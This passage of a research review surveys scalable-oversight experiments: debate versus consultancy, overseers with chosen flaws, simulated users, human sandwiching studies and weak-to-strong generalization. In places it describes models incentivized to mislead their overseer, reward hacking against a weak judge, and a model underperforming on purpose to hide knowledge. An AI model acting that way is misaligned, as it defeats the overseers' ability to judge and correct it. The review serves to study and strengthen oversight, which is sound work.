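Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the model argue for that one. These come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the ASD is zero.

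The same numbers show what is wrong with using consultancy as the baseline for debate. The judge picks the right answer when the consultant is honest, but the wrong one when the consultant lies, because 0.6 is more than one half. If every question went like this, accuracy would be 50%. Now suppose that in a debate the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.57 and the false one 0.43. The ASD is almost the same, about 0.28, but accuracy is 100%. Debate looks far better, although it gives the model almost the same incentive to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the usual comparison shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

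ASD also makes it possible to include the judge's unaided answer as a baseline, since a model could be rewarded simply for agreeing with it. In a trial on 100 math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the scores were:

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

These figures use a version of the metric based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, so the judge was apparently easier to mislead when it could ask questions. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is much smaller, equivalent to the judge's average probability for the true answer rising from about 0.81 to about 0.85. With 100 questions and one judge model, that lead could easily change in a repeat.

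ASD depends on the model arguing for a falsehood as skillfully as a deceptive model would. Current models follow an instruction to argue for the wrong answer, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this only simulates dishonesty.

### Training open models to debate

The experiments described so far only prompted the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. The debaters could read a QuALITY story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations in them.

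The training had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.
2. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, and the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate became each speech's reward.
3. They trained the model to prefer the better speech, using a form of direct preference optimization that takes the size of the difference into account.

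In step 3, the target probability of preferring speech 0 to speech 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(r₀ − r₁))

where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards and γ sets how strongly a difference counts. With γ at 5, for example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.73. Standard preference optimization would treat this pair just like one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

Judge accuracy rose by 4 points after the debaters trained, although they were never rewarded for being right. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it. Arnesen and colleagues also addressed part of the objection to consultancy as a baseline by testing stronger versions of it. In the strongest, the judge reads one consultant for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's argument. This closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, so much of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy came from the judge hearing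 both sides. But accuracy in this version still did not improve as the consultants became more persuasive.

The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model more capable than the 8B debaters. Its disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The study therefore shows that a small open model can learn to debate usefully, but not that one can judge.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the original problem because their judges are weaker than the models they reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from having one model propose an answer and another criticize it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model against a weaker judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from the judge without doing the task well. The judge in this study stays fixed, whereas Lang and colleagues fine-tuned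 the weak model on the debaters' transcripts in their debate experiment.

### Overseers with chosen flaws

Nobody fully understands why a model judge makes mistakes, so it is hard to tell which mistakes an oversight method corrects. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, Yoav, Juan V and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing the overseer as a short program with flaws they chose. They did the work in MATS, a research training program in AI alignment.

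The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames. There are six good words and four bad ones, and Llama 2 7B has to give a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The clue scores one point for each good word guessed. If the clue is "ocean" and the guesser picks "wave", "ship" and "whale" before the bad word "desert", the score is three.

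The overseer judges clues during training by asking which of two words is closer to the clue. It can have one of three flaws. A lazy overseer doesn't go through all the good words, a negligent one overlooks some of the bad words, and a biased one misjudges how similar a word is to the clue. Yoav and colleagues compared three ways of using the overseer:

| Method | Overseer's job | Makes up for laziness | Makes up for negligence | Makes up for bias | Comparisons per clue |
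|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Predict the score | No | No | No | 9.0 |
| Consultancy | Check the good words that the model says it is aiming for | Yes | No | No | 4.5 |
| Critiques | Check a second model's claims that a bad word will come before one of those words | Yes | Yes | No | 2.3 |

These results follow from how the program works. An overseer that no longer has to search for the bad words can't overlook any, and runs with and without a covered flaw gave identical results. Neither form of help could correct bias, since the overseer still makes the final comparison.

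In training runs with a flawless overseer, the basic method scored about 3.3, consultancy 3.1 and critiques 2.95, even though consultancy and critiques trained for twice as many steps. Each step with critiques also took about twice as much compute as a step with consultancy. When the overseer had a flaw that the method didn't cover, the overseer's estimate of the score kept rising while the true score levelled off.

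Yoav and colleagues also gave the model an extra incentive to mislead the overseer. The incentive had to be stronger to do damage under consultancy or critiques than under the basic method.

When an overseer's flaws are artificial, researchers can explain why an oversight method works, which they can't do from an MMLU score. Yoav and colleagues argue that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to carry over to real tasks should be able to name the overseer's weakness and show how the method gets around it. The game can't show whether people are mainly lazy, negligent or biased in this sense.

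### A simulated customer

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment close to what the commenter who wanted the small model to have a hidden goal had in mind. The open model DeepSeek-R1 played a person who wants a website but can't specify it properly. Its private goal was a detailed requirements document based on a real website, but it opened the conversation with only a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site.

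The system under test breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates the rest of the tree after each topic and finally writes its own requirements document. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that this document meets, as judged by another open model, Qwen3-235B. These are the averages over 37 websites:

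| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini, compared with free conversation, which did worse than no conversation at all. Against the coding tool, the gain is 19%. For Claude it is only 2 points. The overall scores also somewhat overstate the method's advantage. A plain average of the five sections of Gemini's documents gives 0.528 for the tree and 0.403 for free conversation, a gain of 31%.

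Zhou and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model to ask better questions, penalizing it each time the simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised it to 0.559, but a real overseer would not have that document.

They also tried the system with one hired non-expert on 10 cases. Scores rose over the conversation, as they had with the simulated user. But this test had no comparison method, so it doesn't show that the tree of questions helps people more than free conversation does.

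### Checking that the model errs as a person would

Zhou and colleagues checked their simulator against people. Human annotators read 272 unfinished conversations, together with the hidden document, and gave the user's next answer. They agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 67.7% of the time.

The two figures are close but measure different things. The simulator's figure covers only the answers on which the annotators agreed, about 196 of the 272. These are presumably the clearer cases, and the simulator still gave a different answer on almost a third of them. A version fine-tuned for the role reached 70.7%. A more capable model can be a worse substitute for a person. Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because Claude and GPT-5 would not play a non-expert convincingly and never answered "don't care" or "don't know".

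Even if a model and people agree on single answers, an oversight method that helps the model may not help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges were 507 people, across five experiments, and eight models, including the open Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

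In the main comparison, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy barely changed it. Most models showed no comparable gain. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not significant (p = .068). A researcher who had piloted debate on Sonnet 4 alone might have abandoned a method that helps people.

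Part of the difference may come from what the judges already knew. People started below chance, partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Those two models started at about 85%, so they had much less room to improve. For a fair comparison, the model overseer should be about as accurate as people before either gets help.

It should also fail on the same questions. The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues applied to pairs of models works here too, with simple right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose a person and a model each judge 70% of 200 debates correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the debates. If they actually match on 76%, then

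κ = (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.43

The model's κ with a person is best compared with the κ between two people, not with 1. If two people agree on 80% of debates, their κ is 0.52. With 200 debates, each κ has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish the model from a second person.

An overall κ can hide differences that matter for oversight, so it's worth checking some tendencies separately, such as how often the overseer sides with a lone consultant. GPT-4 Turbo did so 72% of the time before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it, although the consultant was right only half the time. They corrected this by training it on human verdicts from earlier debates, which also made it more accurate and better calibrated. A replicator could do the same with a small open model, but would have to measure its agreement with people on debates not used in training.

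The last check is to run the best and worst methods from the model-only experiment with a few dozen people. If people rank the two methods in the opposite order, the model overseer is unsuitable for choosing between methods, however high its κ. A sample this small will reveal only a large difference. The percentages in Carro and colleagues' main comparison are consistent with a group of 92 people, and even a 16-point gain was only moderately significant.

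## Sandwiching with human overseers on a small budget

Using models as overseers saves time, but only experiments with people can show whether people can supervise a model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, run outside a large lab, and reanalyzes the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' original experiment. Gabriel Recchia led the work at Modulo Research with funding from Open Philanthropy. The overseen models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this is a low-budget follow-up to the original experiment, not an open-model replication. In both new experiments, people helped by the model did no better than the model alone.

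### Four questions and a chatbot

For Study 1, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the assistant was usually but not always right, and passed on tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. Participants could not look anything up online.

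The researchers first put every question to GPT-3.5. They then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, so anyone who always accepted its original answer would score 75%. Participants scored 55% before the chat and 71% after it, significantly below the model (p = .007).

Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they also missed about 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer when questioned. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in its replies, pieced together the answer from them, or both, so questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. Participants would probably have caught fewer errors if the model had stuck consistently to its false answers.

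#### Arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73% after the chat, compared with 69% for the others. The gain from the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's own score, but the 69% was clearly below it.

On the questions that the model had got wrong, people who had read the arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who had not (p < .001). They were also less easily swayed. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%. Confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.07 with the arguments and by 1.60 without them. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

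Each participant saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so any improvement on those questions raises total accuracy by only a quarter as much. Kenton and colleagues' model judges showed a similar benefit but also rejected more right answers. Recchia and colleagues found no such increase in rejections, but they had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

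The researchers told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, payable if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning. This made no measurable difference, and nobody earned the bonus. The best participant's transcripts raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but that was the highest of 192 results, so luck may explain part of the gain.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

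Why did Bowman and colleagues' participants beat their model by 10 points or more, when these participants could not? Recchia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original transcripts and in those from a repeat of the experiment that the Anthropic team had run with a stronger model. They counted how many messages people sent before giving an answer:

| Transcripts | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
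|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| MMLU, stronger model | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| QuALITY, stronger model | 4.4 | 4.6 |

On MMLU, people who questioned the model for longer were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at checking the model's claims. On 100 four-option questions, a person who knows 43 of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 57, which matches the unaided score on MMLU. The model with a plain prompt also scored 57.

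| | 43 questions the person knows | 57 questions the person doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43.0 | 14.2 | 57.2 |
| Model alone | 24.6 | 32.6 | 57.2 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 43.0 | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4% accuracy for people using the model. The example assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. If the model were instead right on 70% of the questions the person knows, it would be right on only about 48% of the others, and total accuracy would drop to 70%. That would still be higher than the model's 65.6% with the best prompting method.

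The close match shows that deference is enough to explain the MMLU result, but not that people actually deferred. People sent four or five messages on average even before answering correctly, so they did more than copy the model's first reply. The message counts don't show whether people deferred either, because people probably ask more about harder questions and would get more of those wrong even if their questioning helped.

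*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, argues that this strategy would have been useless on QuALITY because participants had no time to read the whole story. I think this goes a little too far. Unaided participants scored 48.6% on QuALITY, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found some answers within five minutes. The same arithmetic gives 72% for a person who defers on the rest, and Bowman and colleagues measured 76.8%. QuALITY is still the better evidence that people checked what the model told them, because they could search the text for the model's quotations.

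As models improve, a person who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer gains less over the model alone, and gains nothing once the model knows everything they know. Recchia and colleagues chose obscure subjects for this reason. A score of 55% on two-option questions is what someone would get by knowing 10% of the answers and guessing the rest. Deferring to the model on the other 90% would raise the score to 77.5%, hardly better than the model alone. Participants would also have had to recognize which answers they knew. When they rated their first answer as more than a guess, they were right only 60% of the time, so sticking with such an answer when the model disagreed would usually have been a mistake.

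A replicator can test for this by asking participants for an answer and a confidence rating before they see any model output. The replicator can then calculate what each person would have scored by keeping their confident answers and accepting the model's answer everywhere else. Only a score above that baseline is evidence of skill at oversight.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

People in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on each question and had no independent source to check. Study 2 gave participants more time and web access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork, all of whom had done well on a trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation.

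For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read a written answer by GPT-4, and revised the estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received six guiding questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a translation that depended on two similar verbs, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each.

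| | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 0.73 | 0.74 | .19 |
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 0.72 | 0.74 | .027 |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 0.75 | 0.74 | .54 |

This null result is informative. The researchers designed the study to detect an improvement of about 8 points, and the spread of scores implies a 95% interval from roughly 3 points worse to 1 point better. Guidance of this quality therefore had no worthwhile benefit on these questions.

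The guidance was mediocre, so better guidance might still help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the suggestions it had marked as high priority.

The difference between the waves is harder to interpret because the researchers changed both the instructions and the pay. People in the first wave had to keep checking GPT-4's claims for the full 20 minutes, even after reaching a conclusion. People in the second wave could stop early and earned $15 for each correct answer. These changes may have removed the harm from the guidance, or the first result may have been due to chance. The researchers didn't assign participants to waves at random, and 39 people are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

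#### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The published averages imply that confidence in its wrong answers rose by about 1.25 in log odds between the first estimate and the last, enough to take someone from 50% to 78%. The same person would have ended at 85% to 88% for right answers, so research did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

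Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a participant is 75% sure that GPT-4's answer is right, and 20 minutes of research would uncover a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But finding one should make confidence fall sharply, and in log odds these falls outweigh the small rises, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should go down.

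Participants' notes suggest why it went up. One participant researched a wrong answer, found nothing to dispute it, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another checked GPT-4's answer against each of the questions GPT-4 had suggested and took the agreement as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs.

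The diagnosis is plausible, but the questions may also have misled anyone who researched them. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to only 12 of them, and all were on difficult specialist subjects. Measuring confidence among people who research the same questions without seeing an answer first would separate the two explanations.

The study included a group that used web search alone, but it had only ten members. They averaged 73%, the same as people with GPT-4's help, though with so few people the true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost all of them. Seeing the model's answers seems to have moved everyone's scores closer to its own 75%, raising those of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones.

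Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top-scoring participants had searched. The model then imitated those searches on new questions, but its answers were no more accurate than when it was asked directly.

### Help that leaves room for disagreement

These results come from models that were already old when the paper appeared, but a more recent low-budget study had the same problem. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), part of the SPAR research program, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 people through Prolific and compared their answers with GPT-5-mini's. Across eight datasets, the model was right on 68.9% of questions, while the majority answer from a small group of people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect knowledge of when to defer to them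 could have raised the combined score to at most 77.8%. Choosing between the two answers based on both sides' confidence gained only 0.4 points.

On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. In Study 1, by contrast, the benefit of the two arguments appeared on the questions the model had got wrong. One reason for the difference may be that GPT-5-mini listed its preferred answer and a runner-up instead of arguing equally hard for both. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

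Hiding the model's verdict seems to work better than showing it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims that an AI assistant was unsure about. When the assistant showed only the evidence and search results, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims it had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Other forms of assistance helped more when the assistant was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

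But an overseer can't always avoid knowing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone checking whether a powerful model is trustworthy will have a good idea of what it would say, and may lean that way before the check begins. They therefore recommend comparing any oversight method with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. They knew of no method that had beaten this baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

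Debate improved people's accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but the experiment does not fill that gap. Its single adviser argued for an assigned answer, so people would have gained nothing by trusting the adviser. The judges also could not know which side the model itself favored. Repeating the experiment with judges who are told this would show whether debate still improves accuracy when people are tempted to defer to the model.

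### What the participants cost

A student with a small grant could afford to repeat Study 1. Each participant received £18.16 for about 65 minutes, of which only 29 were spent on the four questions. For 192 people, that comes to about £3,500, not counting Prolific's fees, a 20-person pilot or the people the researchers excluded and replaced.

Study 2 was far more expensive. At $17.50 per question, each participant earned $840 for all 48, so the basic payments came to about $89,000. Bonuses probably brought the total to between $109,000 and $116,000:

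| Payment | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 106 people × $840 | $89,000 |
| Wave 2: $20 each for reading the instructions | $800 |
| Wave 2: $15 per correct answer on 45 questions, at about 75% accuracy | $19,600 |
| Wave 1: up to $100 each for written reasoning | up to $6,700 |

These figures leave out the ten people who worked without AI, the experts who checked the questions, and Upwork's fees. The models' answers would have cost almost nothing by comparison. Most of the expense is research time, about 1,700 hours across 5,088 answers. A study like this needs a funder, but it doesn't need special hardware or access to a lab's private models. Bowman and colleagues hired only five people for each of their two tasks, so wages for either task would have been much lower.

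Anyone with less money has to choose which finding to test. Detecting a modest difference between two oversight methods takes many answers. Testing the rise in confidence takes only one group, because each person's later estimates are compared with their own first one. If 50 people each answered 12 questions, including three for which the model gave a wrong answer, the study would cost about $10,500 at Study 2's basic rate and provide 150 cases in which the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues have released their code and data, which reduces preparation. A replicator could replace GPT-4's answers with those of a current open model, but would have to check its accuracy first. If it answered nearly all the questions correctly, there would be too few errors for participants to catch, and the experiment would need harder questions and new experts to verify them.

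## How far the small experiments resemble the oversight problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from human oversight of more capable AI, both of which could make their results look too good. Future models may copy human errors more readily than today's students copy the errors of small models, and the students' pretraining data already contains examples of people doing the test tasks. Most replications also differ from human oversight because the experimenters have the correct answers, they assume the student is trying, and a small student may lack the knowledge the weak labels are supposed to elicit.

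### Copying human errors

A student with human supervisors might learn to predict their verdicts instead of the correct ones, which would leave its PGR near zero. Experiments with small supervisors understate this risk because a model pretrained on human writing has had much more practice at predicting human mistakes than at predicting those of a half-billion-parameter model.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt and asking the student what it thought, so the student could match its supervisor perfectly by repeating the verdict. Across nine language tasks, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain. No human supervisor would be quite this easy to imitate, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what would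 happen under human supervision.

In a milder experiment, they kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed only how predictable the errors were. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activations for SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were just as inaccurate, the student did much better than its labels. The experiment is easy to repeat with an open model because the language model needs no training.

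To check whether results from model supervisors carry over to people, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. The nearest published experiment used adults. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model given correct labels reached 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave accuracy below 80%, but only 53.8% of the labels in those prompts were right, so the model may have had too little to learn from.

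A direct test would train the same student separately on three equally accurate sets of labels: one from people, one from a small model, and one from an answer key with random errors added. If human errors are easier to imitate, the copy rate should be highest on the human labels. The answer key shouldn't be a majority vote of annotators, because that would count the mistakes most people make as correct.

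Some small models may be easy to imitate too. A LessWrong post from November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that the usual explanation of the effect assumes a student trained on little AI-generated text. If the student's pretraining data included a lot of the supervisor's writing, the student could copy the supervisor more easily. A replicator could test this by continuing to pretrain one copy of the student on the supervisor's text and another on text from an unrelated model, then training both on the same weak labels.

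### Tasks the student has already seen

Questions like those in SciQ are very likely in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 series. A student model pretrained on many correct answers to similar questions may need little help to produce more. Knowledge that nobody has written down would have to be learned some other way and might be harder to elicit. This difference, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, therefore also makes the results look too good.

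Leakage may distort some comparisons more than others. Burns and colleagues suspect that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work best on tasks the model has seen before. On seven language tasks, prompts with five correctly labeled examples did poorly in most of their models but rivaled fine-tuning in the largest. They haven't tested the explanation, but if it is right, prompting could lose that advantage on tasks missing from the pretraining data. Leakage may also have contributed to their improvement on ChatGPT preference data, which came from first training the student on the text of the conversations, including some replies written by people or stronger models.

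Their image experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoids the problem, because the DINO students had learned from unlabeled photographs, with no examples of people classifying images. The paper reports PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 for these students, somewhat lower than with the released code. The effect can therefore occur without leakage, but the experiment doesn't show how large it would be in a language model. It also trained only one new layer of each student, which limits how closely a student can copy its supervisor.

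Yao and colleagues showed that students need enough pretraining to beat their supervisors, but they varied the amount of pretraining, not its content. Testing for leakage would require pretraining two small models on the same text, but removing everything related to one task from the second model's copy. Testing with an invented subject would take less compute. For example, a student could read the rules of a made-up board game without seeing anyone judge a move, and then train on a supervisor's flawed labels of moves as legal or illegal.

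The LessWrong post gofurther, arguing that if weak labels work by steering the student towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, the best result one can expect is roughly the best human performance in that data. Going beyond this would depend on how neural networks happen to generalize. The blog-post experiment shows that a model can do better than the particular people labeling its data, but it doesn't test this limit because the model was trained on plenty of text by men and women.

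### The answer key

A real overseer of a more capable model can't calculate PGR, because there is no strong ceiling to measure. Correct labels can also influence an experimenter's choices, even in research on label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free probes, including contrast-consistent search, but chose each probe's orientation by its ROC AUC, which requires correct labels. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a real overseer would need another way to choose the orientation.

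To measure the resulting bias, one team could develop a method without access to any correct labels, commit to a single set of predictions, and estimate their accuracy. A second team would then grade the predictions. The difference between this score and the score from the usual procedure would show how much access to the correct labels had helped. The first team's estimate would also be useful, since Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem.

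Relying on an answer key also restricts which questions an experiment can include. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the value judgments, but none did so reliably. The researchers also used a dataset of public statements that had a political leaning. The prompt was about factual accuracy, but most methods sorted the statements by leaning. Without correct labels, an overseer might have mistaken those scores for judgments of accuracy.

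### Willingness and knowledge

Weak-to-strong experiments also assume that the student gives the best answer it can. Burns and colleagues make this explicit in their wider plan for aligning advanced AI, which assumes that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals or deceive their developers. A model that underperformed on purpose could seem to lack knowledge it had, so results from students that do their best may overstate how well the method would work on such a model. An ordinary replication can't test this assumption, so it needs separate research.

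A small student's missing knowledge biases the results in the other direction, because a method that would help a larger model can seem useless when the student has nothing to elicit. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the model generated its own labels, choosing ones that were logically consistent and easy to predict from each other. On questions about common misconceptions, this did somewhat worse than correct labels with Llama 8B but about as well with Llama 70B. The researchers also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it was worse at math and coding.

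When a student does poorly, a linear probe fitted to correct labels after weak training can help show whether the knowledge was missing. If the probe scores well but the student's own answers are poor, the student has the knowledge and training has failed to bring it out. Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy from probes on the original model, 78% from probes on the same model after training on weak labels, and 82% from full fine-tuning on correct labels.

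### When weak labels do harm

Burns and colleagues mostly compare the student with its supervisor. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that this sets the bar too low, and that the student should also beat the strong model as it was before weak training. (Burns and colleagues did make that comparison on chess puzzles, where some students failed it.)

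They tested this with finished assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, as students. In one task, four small models answered questions in the voice of a pirate. The small models got the style right but often got the facts wrong. Falcon 7B, for example, named John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman. Students trained on such answers learned the style but became less accurate. In a second task, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on small models' solutions to math problems often made it worse at math.

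Their theory explains why. It treats the trained student as a blend of its supervisor and the original strong model:

student = (supervisor + η · original) / (1 + η)

η measures how strongly training keeps the student near its starting point. The supervisor and the original model both have systematic errors. Under the paper's assumptions, these errors never cancel, so no amount of data makes the student fully correct.

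The theorem rules out a perfect student, but not a positive PGR or even a student that beats the original strong model. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.4, the original model's is 0.5, and the overlap between their errors (the average product of the two) is 0.1. With η = 1, the student's squared error is (0.4 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.275, which is lower than either.

Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before training. The strong model writes its own answer to each training question, using several of the supervisor's answers as examples, and then trains on the answers it wrote. The table compares this method with two from Burns and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini as the student. GPT-4o graded the answers to 100 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the figures are averages over the four supervisors.

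| Method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The last row is weak evidence about the real confidence loss, because outsiders can't change the loss when they fine-tune OpenAI's models. The researchers instead trained the student on two answers to each question, the supervisor's and the student's own. On a second set of questions, refinement again kept the content more accurate than the chain did, but transferred less of the style.

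Refinement also has limits. The first paper proves that refinement finds the right style as the number of examples grows, provided the supervisor's errors never resemble a different style. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a more general case, in which flawed examples can mislead the strong model about what the supervisor is demonstrating, and some error remains. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no math from training on unrefined weak labels. Refined labels worked better, but not as well as high-quality solutions.

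They also describe an idealized procedure that does reach the correct answer under their assumptions. It uses the weak answers only to identify which of the strong model's own ways of answering is the one people want. In the pirate task, they sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the supervisor's answers. The student learned the style without losing accuracy. They warn that the procedure may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning, where the strong model's answers may not fall into obvious groups.

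The results conflict with those of Burns and colleagues partly because of the choice of students. Somerstep and colleagues started with assistants that could already answer the questions, so training on bad labels could make them worse. A base model with a new classification head can't answer until it has trained on some labels. Which choice is more realistic depends on whether developers apply weak supervision before or after a model has become a useful assistant.

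### Whether small replications are informative

The main argument for small replications is that one person can quickly try an idea on many pairs of models without recruiting anyone. Burns and colleagues add that a good method should be useful before superhuman models exist. If GPT-3-level supervision could train GPT-4 to follow instructions well, for example, developers would need far fewer human labels. They would count it as evidence against the approach if nothing from this research ever proved useful in that way.

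Small replications can also help researchers rule out bad methods early. Most of the differences described above make the student's job easier than it would be in the real oversight problem. A method that fails under those conditions will probably fail under harder ones, as long as the student had the relevant knowledge. Success is weaker evidence, because nobody has measured how much each difference inflates the result.

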